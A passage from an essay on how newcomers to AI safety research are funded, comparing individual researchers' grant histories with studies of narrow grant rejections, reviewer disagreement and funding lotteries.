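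Christiano then paid rmoehn for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020. rmoehn had settled on an income of $5,000 a month, so the total was perhaps $45,000. He wrote another program related to the one at Ought, defined 23 possible research projects and ran experiments for one of them. He also kept a calendar of events in the field and organised a remote writing group.

These results did not persuade Christiano to continue. The Long-Term Future Fund and a fund run by the EA Foundation both turned him down. AI Safety Camp had accepted him for a camp in Toronto and chosen his proposal for one of its teams, but he could not find money to live on for the three months it would take.

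rmoehn blamed himself rather than the funders. He thought his results were not obviously good enough, and that he had not got to know the people who could have vouched for him. He lived far from the places where researchers meet and did not want to move, for family reasons. He also knew more than most young researchers about making software but less about mathematics and machine learning. A single job application could take him a week.

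At first, one researcher thought his biggest mistake was trying to produce results and get hired before he had learned the basics of machine learning. Nine months later, he thought projects might have been fine if they had all been in one area, so that each built on the last. The first explanation suggests a grant for study, and the second suggests a grant for longer work on a single subject.

His profile under *I'm leaving AI alignment* now directs readers to projects that "we're sponsoring" through Ashgro, a fiscal sponsor, which suggests that he later returned to the field to help other people administer their grants.

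### Why the two careers went differently

rmoehn and Bloom each got their first money from one person who could decide without a committee, Christiano in one case and an FTX regrantor in the other. rmoehn had trouble with his second grant, when he had to convince people who did not know him and his work was scattered across several subjects. Bloom applied to the Long-Term Future Fund with one clear result and a strong reference.

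Bloom also applied at a better time. The fund was accepting more than twice the share of applications it had in 2020, so rmoehn might have done better two years later with the same evidence. Bloom himself credits his years at a start-up, which he says taught him to build things without help and to explain why they were worth building. But he warned against reading much into his success, since he thought he could have got funding even if his ideas had been bad.

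Any of these differences could explain the outcome, and two cases are too few to tell which one did. Manifund publicized Bloom's case, out of about 200 funded projects, because he had done well, and rmoehn wrote up his failure because he thought it might be useful to others. Someone who ran out of savings after three months and went back to an ordinary job has little reason to publish anything. It is therefore impossible to tell from these accounts how long a typical newcomer waits, how many give up, or how many of those who give up would have done good work.

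These accounts don't show what a grant caused, either. The manager who assessed Bloom for Bergal and colleagues expected him to look for money elsewhere if refused, so he might have built similar tools anyway. Finding out would require comparing funded applicants with refused ones, as MATS could do using its waiting list.

### An applicant in 2026

In *What I Learned About EA Funding by Trying to Get Some* (2026), Terri Clark describes getting stuck on paperwork. Clark lives in a small town in Michigan, had no contacts among AI safety funders, and learned of the Survival and Flourishing Fund from a newsletter. The application was for a local server with rules that would let an AI system refuse unethical requests and let people shut it down.

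Clark started on Manifund and could not work out whether it was a crowdfunding site, a fiscal sponsor or both, which varies by case. After days of trying, Clark formed a company instead, but the fund required companies to have a business bank account. An online bank refused to open one, probably because the company was only days old and the co-founder had a poor credit score. A local bank was still processing the request when Clark wrote the essay. Clark had also filled in the fund's template for charities before discovering that companies had a different one.

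One of the fund's evaluators, who had publicly offered to read draft descriptions, told Clark that the draft was too abstract. Clark rewrote it before the deadline, which the fund allows even after an application has been submitted. Those few minutes of feedback may have helped the application more than the week spent forming a company.

The essay has some limits as evidence. Clark wrote it with help from an AI model, before knowing the result, and used part of it to promote Clark's own grant evaluation system. Clark also writes that more than 95% of people who apply for a speculation grant get one, which looks like a misreading of the fund's figure for evaluated applications.

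The complaint about paperwork is easier to believe, because the requirements were real. Lightcone Commons has since dropped its legal entity requirement, which would have saved Clark most of that week. That time matters a good deal to someone facing a deadline, but it is a small part of the wait for a beginner who has already spent a year learning the subject.

### How people pay for the unfunded months

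rmoehn's $5,000 a month had to cover social insurance, days lost to accounts and taxes, and savings for gaps between grants. That is less than the $7,000 a month that the Long-Term Future Fund might have paid the graduate in the earlier example. At rmoehn's rate, six months cost $30,000 and three years cost $180,000.

Raemon (2018), in *“Taking AI Risk Seriously” (thoughts by Critch)*, describes well-known advice from Andrew Critch, who founded the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. Critch told people with enough money to live comfortably for three years to quit their jobs, study AI full-time, decide what to do and do it. He thought they might need only six months to two years' worth of the money, and the rest would keep financial worry from spoiling their thinking. The advice was only for people who could already direct their own study and had no comparably important plans.

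Even with these conditions, few people could follow Critch's advice. Someone who saves $1,500 a month needs 20 months to put aside $30,000 and ten years to put aside $180,000. The advice suits well-paid programmers in their thirties much better than recent graduates. He was also answering a question about where to donate, and his main point was that people should invest in their own ability to think before giving away their last spare dollar. He meant the study to help them understand what was happening in AI, whether or not they became researchers.

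Critch thought major donors should fund people who had no savings, but he understood why they seldom did. Two or three years of living costs is a lot to risk on someone who is hard to evaluate, and an open offer attracts people who mainly want the money. A donor who backs the wrong person gets nothing, while people who spend their own savings at least come away with a better idea of how AI might change their lives.

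Doing research alongside a part-time job is slower but needs no savings. rmoehn supported himself this way for most of 2017 and 2018, but his research did not get him hired. A commenter on his post thought he would have done better to work as a machine learning engineer at an ordinary company for a year or two before applying to a safety team, and rmoehn agreed. Another commenter gave up on alignment around 2005, became a software engineer, and returned in 2017 to do research as an unpaid hobby.

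A third way is to live more cheaply. The EA Hotel, later renamed CEEALAR, opened in 2018 in Blackpool, an English seaside town with low property prices. It was set up to give people free or subsidised room and board while they studied or did research. Savings of $15,000 last three months at rmoehn's rate. If free lodging cut a resident's other costs to $1,000 a month, the same money would last 15 months. But residents have to move to Blackpool, and rmoehn could not have done so because he stayed in Kagoshima for his family's sake.

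### How long newcomers take to become useful

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (2022) that paying newcomers for a few months achieves little if they need years. He was responding to people who wanted to fund nearly everyone who asked, on the same hits-based argument that Manifund uses. That argument requires the bets to be different, and he thought newcomers' ideas were too alike. He guessed that 75% of those from machine learning first suggest some version of training one AI system to help align another. People with a more theoretical background tend to reinvent methods for an AI system to infer what people want from their behavior, as Wentworth did with his first idea.

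If 100 newcomers each have an independent idea with a 2% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 87%. If 75 of them instead share a single idea, which works for all of them or for none, the chance falls to 41% for the same amount of funding.

Wentworth guessed that most newcomers take about five years to get from their first bad idea to something plausibly useful, but warned that he had very little data. At $5,000 a month, five years would cost $300,000, nearly five times the average BlueDot career transition grant. He believed newcomers could take much less time if they looked hard for flaws in their own plans. In one exercise, a group proposes a plan, finds a way it could fail, repairs it and starts again. He had the impression that his training programme at MATS had saved the median participant about three years, which would leave two years, or $120,000. He taught the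 programme himself, and nobody has checked his estimate against people who were not in it.

A commenter argued that funders shouldn't reject people for flawed first ideas, because people who can work full-time will probably outgrow them sooner. Wentworth replied that he wanted funders to pay newcomers specifically to outgrow those ideas, instead of hoping it would happen as a side effect of a research project. His argument therefore favours career transition grants that come with criticism from other people over project grants for beginners' first ideas. He suggested measuring the success of a planned shared house for new researchers in Berlin partly by how often residents changed projects. By that measure, Bloom's switch to sparse autoencoders was a good sign. In *(My suggestions) On Beginner Steps in AI Alignment*, Bloom had recommended Wentworth's post to other beginners.

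Experienced researchers disagree about which ideas are bad. One commenter called the common suggestions reasonable research topics that newcomers mistake for complete solutions, and in 2023 OpenAI set up a large programme to build AI systems that would do alignment research. Others worried that newcomers trained to reject an idea would never discover that the standard objection was wrong. Wentworth said that for this reason he gave his students little direct feedback and preferred them to argue with people they would readily contradict.

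*AGI safety career advice* gives a much shorter estimate for experimental work. It says newcomers who can program and know first-year university mathematics can start deep learning research and learn the rest as they go. Bloom's career fits this, since he had a result good enough for a $50,000 grant within about a year of leaving his job, but rmoehn could program well and still struggled. The two estimates differ partly because an experiment on an existing model can succeed or fail within months, while it may take years to learn why a plan for controlling far more capable systems would not work. A funder can therefore learn more from a six-month grant about a beginner who runs experiments than about one who develops theories.

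### Whether beginners should work alone

Critics of funding beginners to work alone say hardly any other field leaves its juniors unsupervised. A researcher working alone gets feedback slowly and has trouble telling a bad idea from a good one that needs another month. If the research fails, they have little to show an employer, while a student who finishes a mediocre doctorate still has the degree. People also rarely become senior researchers without working alongside one.

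Both careers offer some support for this. rmoehn said he would have benefited greatly in 2016 from a patient mentor who kept steering him back to the right path. Bloom did his best-known work after he had found a supervisor.

The usual reply, as in Bloom's case at the Long-Term Future Fund, is that the beginner may not get a supervised job. Getting into a doctoral programme can also be harder than getting a grant. This reply is fair, but it only helps applicants who would learn something useful alone. Some people make a comparison with Einstein, who did his most famous early work outside a university, but his case is very weak evidence about an ordinary beginner.

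When the question of working independently came up on his Manifund proposal, Bloom suggested that some people should do so even if a mentor would help them, because mentors are scarce and somebody else may need one more. An experienced researcher had told him that he might be learning more than he would at an organisation, though Bloom knew that Nanda disagreed. Although he worked independently, he regularly discussed his work with alignment researchers, and Jay Bailey, a software engineer with his own funding, had begun to help him.

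His software partly solved the other problem, having nothing to show. Other people can use a well-made tool even if its author's theory turns out to be wrong. A beginner who plans to release working code after two months takes less risk than one who promises an insight after six, and the funder can check the work sooner.

Funders could also pay for supervision as part of the grant. rmoehn wanted a weekly video call with someone who would set the structure, because he didn't know what structure was good. An hour a week for six months at $100 an hour would cost $2,600, less than a tenth of a $30,000 grant. Finding a mentor is harder than paying for one, and rmoehn still didn't know how to do it after four years in the field. A grantmaker who reads hundreds of applications and consults experts about them is much better placed to make the introduction.

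## What studies of science grants show about narrow rejections

Researchers who study science funding can partly measure what a grant or a refusal causes by comparing applicants who narrowly won a grant with applicants who narrowly missed one. The stories of Bloom and rmoehn can't show this effect.

### How a cut-off reveals the effect of a grant

Comparing all winners with all losers is misleading, because funders try to pick people who would do well anyway. This bias is much smaller near the cut-off. Suppose a funder scores proposals out of 100 and can afford everything above 70. An applicant with 71 and an applicant with 69 are probably about equally good, since a different reviewer might well have swapped them, but only one gets the money. If, across many such pairs, the winners' and losers' careers differ on average ten years later, the grant is the likely cause. Statisticians call this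 comparison a regression discontinuity design.

The method assumes that applicants can't adjust their scores to land just above the funding cutoff, that reviewers don't raise favourites' scores to get them over it, and that nothing else affecting careers changes at the cutoff. Researchers can check whether applicants just above and just below it had similar publications beforehand, but not whether they were equally determined. They also need to follow everyone, including people who gave up. Even a perfect study of this kind reveals little about applicants who missed by a wide margin.

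### Early-career grants in the Netherlands

*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) applied the method to the main Dutch grant programme for young scientists. The "Matthew effect" is the tendency of past success to bring more success. In the programme, recent PhDs compete for a grant of €250,000 and can later apply for a mid-career grant of up to €800,000. The programme suits the method because every winner had a higher score than every loser. The study compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers.

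| Later outcome | Narrow winners | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 59% | 40% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 26% | 10% |
| Full professor in 2018 | 28% | 19% |

After eight years, the narrow winners had received about €180,000 more in later grants than the near misses. Winning had not led them to publish more or be cited more. The first award itself may have impressed later reviewers, or the money may have given winners time to write better proposals.

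Part of the gap arose because near misses were less likely to apply for a mid-career grant. Of those who did apply, about 25% won, compared with 44% of the narrow winners who applied. If near misses had applied as often as winners and kept their 25% success rate, about 15% of all near misses would have won, which closes roughly 30% of the gap. If winners had applied as rarely as near misses, the share of all winners who won a mid-career grant would have fallen from 26% to about 18%, which closes about half the gap. The difference in application rates therefore probably explains about 30% to 50% of the gap, though the near misses who didn't apply may have had worse chances than those who did.

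Most of these people had decided not to compete, though they had not left academia or moved abroad. Bol and colleagues suggest telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came, since those who mistake a narrow rejection for a clear one may give up too early.

### Near misses at the National Institutes of Health

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) fund most American academic medical research, and their standard project grant is the R01. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared 561 scientists who narrowly won an R01 with 623 who narrowly missed one, using applications from 1990 to 2005. All of them had first applied to the NIH within the previous three years. The two groups were indistinguishable on 11 characteristics, including earlier publications, citations and the standing of their universities. The winners then received an average of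 $1.3 million over five years.

Wang and colleagues estimate that a near miss carried a 12.6% chance of leaving the NIH system permanently within ten years. These applicants had years of training and published research, so a single rejection can evidently end even a well-established attempt at a career.

The near misses who stayed published about as many papers per person as the winners who stayed, but a larger share of their papers were highly cited. In the first five years, 16.1% of the near misses' papers were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers. The near misses also received about $290,000 less NIH money each over those five years, and they don't seem to have made up the difference from other funders.

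This is compatible with the Dutch result. Bol and colleagues counted later funding for everyone in each group, including people who won none. Wang and colleagues counted citations, and only for people who applied to the NIH again or received more of its money. A rejection can make people less likely to continue, and those who do continue can still write better papers than average.

### Whether rejection makes researchers better

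Wang and colleagues concluded that failure seems to improve the people who persevere. The obvious alternative explanation is a selection effect, in which weaker researchers are more likely to quit after a refusal, so those who remain look better even though nobody has improved.

To test this, the study removed the least successful winners until both groups had shrunk by the same amount. The near misses were still ahead. An invented example shows how the test works and where it can fail. Suppose each group starts with 100 people, and everyone who stays writes 20 papers.

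| | Narrow winners | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| People who stay | 90 | 78 |
| Papers | 1,800 | 1,560 |
| Hit papers | 239 | 251 |
| Share of papers that are hits | 13.3% | 16.1% |

The test removes 12 of the 90 winners. Even if those 12 had written no hits, the other 78 would have 239 hits in 1,560 papers, or 15.3%. That is still below 16.1%, so selection seems unable to explain the whole gap.

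But the test ignores the 10 winners who left on their own. Suppose they were ordinary researchers who left for family reasons and would otherwise have written 27 more hits, bringing the winners' total to 266. The near misses began equally able, so they too could have written 266 if everyone had stayed. If the 22 near misses who left would have written none of those, the 78 who stayed would have written all 266, and hits would make up 17.1% of their papers. Selection alone could then produce a bigger gap than the one observed.

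This is an extreme case, but later evidence points the same way. Researchers have since repeated both comparisons on 109,624 applications to six funders in Canada and Europe. Among people who applied again, near misses had more citations in the meantime than narrow winners. The difference disappeared when the comparison included people who never reapplied. Refused applicants probably reapplied mainly when their recent papers had done well, while winners reapplied regardless.

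The advantage in later funding held up better, though it was much smaller than in the Netherlands. Near the cut-off, 20% of winners and 18% of near misses later won a bigger grant from the same funder, a gap that could be due to chance. The effect was clearer in a statistical model of all the applications. For an average applicant, the chance of applying again within five years was 36% after a success and 29% after a refusal. Earlier winners did not get consistently better scores from reviewers. On this evidence, most of the damage comes from people not applying again, although someone who went to a different funder would also be counted as not reapplying.

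British data also suggest that grants change careers more than they change research. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (Stavropoulou and Viney, 2026) followed 814 people who reached the last stage of the Medical Research Council's early-career competitions between 2006 and 2016. Winners later attracted more research income but overall did not publish more or get more citations. Women who won were cited more than women who lost, but there was no such difference among men. The study weighted the two groups to match on age, publications and other recorded traits. This is less convincing than comparing applicants just above and below a funding cut-off, because the board may have seen qualities that the records don't show. The unweighted data are discouraging for newcomers, because applicants who already had some research funding had about twice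 the odds of winning, even after allowing for their publications and citations.

### How far reviewers agree

Near misses and narrow winners are alike partly because reviewers can't rank them reliably. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated the NIH review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. They found that reviewers of the same application did not agree on its quality, in either their scores or their written comments. The result depended more on who reviewed an application than on what it proposed. One of the researchers told Hamilton (2018, *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*) that each reviewer was consistent, but different reviewers gave very different scores for the same number of weaknesses.

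Panel discussion made reviewers seem to agree more than they did. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08. After the reviewers talked in panels, agreement within each panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05. Each panel had reached a shared opinion that differed from those of other panels.

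The NIH had eventually funded all 25 applications, so the reviewers were comparing good proposals with each other. A later experiment addressed this limitation by having 412 scientists review 48 applications, some funded and some not, and agreement was still low.

Larger data sets show more agreement, though not much. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) covers 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review, meaning the share of the variation in scores that reflects differences between applications, was between 0.18 and 0.29. Averaging several reviews raises reliability, but one funder, which used fewer than five reviewers per application, would need 14 to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability.

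If a single review has a reliability of 0.25, and quality and errors both follow a bell curve, one reviewer will put two randomly chosen applications in the right order about 67% of the time. The right order here is the one that a very large number of reviewers would give on average. Four reviewers together will get it right about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. For two applications close to the cut-off, both reviewer figures are much closer to 50%.

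Hiring better experts may not reduce disagreement among reviewers. In the Norwegian data, reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed roughly 15% more than general panel members. Persistently harsh or generous reviewers accounted for only 3% of the variation in disagreement.

*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found very high agreement among the experts who assess a large European Union scheme, across several types of grants and several years. The conflict with the Norwegian study is partly about what "agreement" means. The Norwegian reviewers' scores were on average only about 0.6 points from an application's mean score, on a scale from 1 to 7, but the applications differed so little that this was enough to scramble their order.

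### Drawing lots among acceptable applications

If reviewers can't rank the applications near the cut-off, a funder could choose among them by lottery. Pier and her co-authors recommended having reviewers remove the weaker proposals and then holding a lottery among the rest, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *No Agreement Among Reviewers of Grant Applications*.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers are better at identifying poor applications than the best ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved money 81–82% of the time for poor applications and 33–35% for the best ones. Part of the difference is an artefact of the scoring, because failing scores covered a much wider range, so two reviewers could give quite different scores and still both fail the application.

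The 2025 review *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes two versions of the partial lottery. In the two-step version, reviewers decide which applications are acceptable, and a draw picks the winners from among them. The three-step version also funds the best applications outright, so only the middle group enters the draw. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has run such a scheme since 2013. According to *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?*, funders are mainly motivated by fairness, because a draw can't favour a famous university or a familiar name. They also hope to save time on deadlocked panels and to fund a wider range of ideas.

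A large German funder drew lots before peer review, so reviewers read only the applications that had been drawn. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* compares this with the funder's earlier procedure. Submissions from women rose by 10% and funded projects led by women by 23%. The estimated cost of the whole process was 68% lower than for ordinary single-stage peer review, and about half of the applicants preferred the new method. Other things may have changed between the two periods, and these results don't show whether the research was any better.

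A lottery limited to acceptable applications may do little for unknown AI safety applicants. In the earlier worked example, newcomers who passed a quick reading had a 28% chance of doing useful work, but the funder required 40%, so none of them would have qualified for the draw. They would benefit only if the funder also lowered its standard for entry, perhaps for small trial grants.

An advantage of a draw for those who lose is that other funders have no reason to hold the loss against them, provided they know the applicant was good enough to enter. The funder can also compare the winners with the losers, which is a better test of what its grants achieve than any study of near misses.

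### When the next chance is years away

A narrow refusal also hurts more when the applicant has to wait longer to try again. Raptis, Gasque and colleagues describe this problem in American space physics in *Funding Landscape of Early-Career Scientists* (November 2026). NASA's early-career programme accepts people within ten years of their doctorate but doesn't run every year, so a rejected applicant may no longer be eligible when it next opens.

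| Competition | Proposals | Selected in full | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 50 | 9 | 18% |
| 2020 | 54 | 14 | 26% |
| 2022 | 47 | 13 | 28% |
| 2024 | 88 | 5 | 6% |

NASA had expected to make 8 to 12 awards in 2024 but made five, and did not explain why. Someone with average chances had about a 46% chance of winning at least once if they applied in 2020 and 2022, and about a 32% chance if they applied in 2022 and 2024.

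Delays add to the problem. NASA said it would release its 2026 call for research proposals in July, but never did. In October it promised the 2027 call by January, which would leave 18 months between calls. A researcher on a two-year contract could spend most of it waiting, and one whose visa depends on having a job may have to leave research before learning whether there will be a grant to apply for.

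Raptis and colleagues also surveyed 30 established researchers, whose doctorates dated from 1972 to 2016. Twenty thought funding was clearly harder to get than when they started. Many had faced low success rates themselves, but they remembered being able to count on another opportunity after a refusal. The survey didn't include people who never got another opportunity and left the field, so past funding may look more dependable than it was.

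### How much applies to AI safety

Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of AI safety grants. The applicants in these studies were very different from a newcomer with no track record. Nearly all had doctorates, and most had a university or institute behind them. Several reviewers scored their applications under formal rules. The grants were far larger than the few months' living costs a newcomer asks for.

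The finding that a grant makes little difference to a person's output is the least likely to transfer to AI safety. A refused medical researcher usually still has a laboratory, colleagues and perhaps a salary from another source. Someone living on savings may have to stop working, and the field then loses everything they would have done. Refusals may therefore also drive out a larger share of AI safety applicants than the 12.6% at the NIH. However, most AI safety funders have no limit on years since a doctorate, and an applicant can usually try another funder within weeks.

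Reviewers are probably unreliable in AI safety too. AI safety researchers disagree about which problems matter, so there is little reason to expect their scores to be more consistent than those of Norwegian scientists. A funder that lets one person decide would then be relying on scores with a reliability of about 0.2 or 0.3. This is a reason for funders to ask a second reader about borderline applications, and for applicants to treat one narrow refusal as weak evidence about their ability and apply elsewhere.

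The suggestion that rejection strengthens people is a poor basis for policy. Wang and colleagues warn against deliberately putting obstacles in the way of junior scientists, and their result may be due to selection. Even if the effect is real, they found it in trained researchers who narrowly missed funding, and a beginner with no track record may be far below the funding cutoff.

AI safety funders could use their own records to study the effects of narrow rejections. The Long-Term Future Fund scored applications against a numerical threshold and narrowly refused many of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the Dutch one, 26% against 10%, a study would need about 90 people on each side of the threshold. The fund handled 825 applications in 11 months, so several years of records might contain enough. The fund also raised its threshold after FTX collapsed, so people with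 the same score got opposite answers a few weeks apart. But other funding was disappearing at the same time, so comparing applicants before and after the change would mix the effect of refusal with the effect of the collapse. Comparing applicants on either side of the threshold in the same month would avoid this, but someone would have to trace the ones who gave up.
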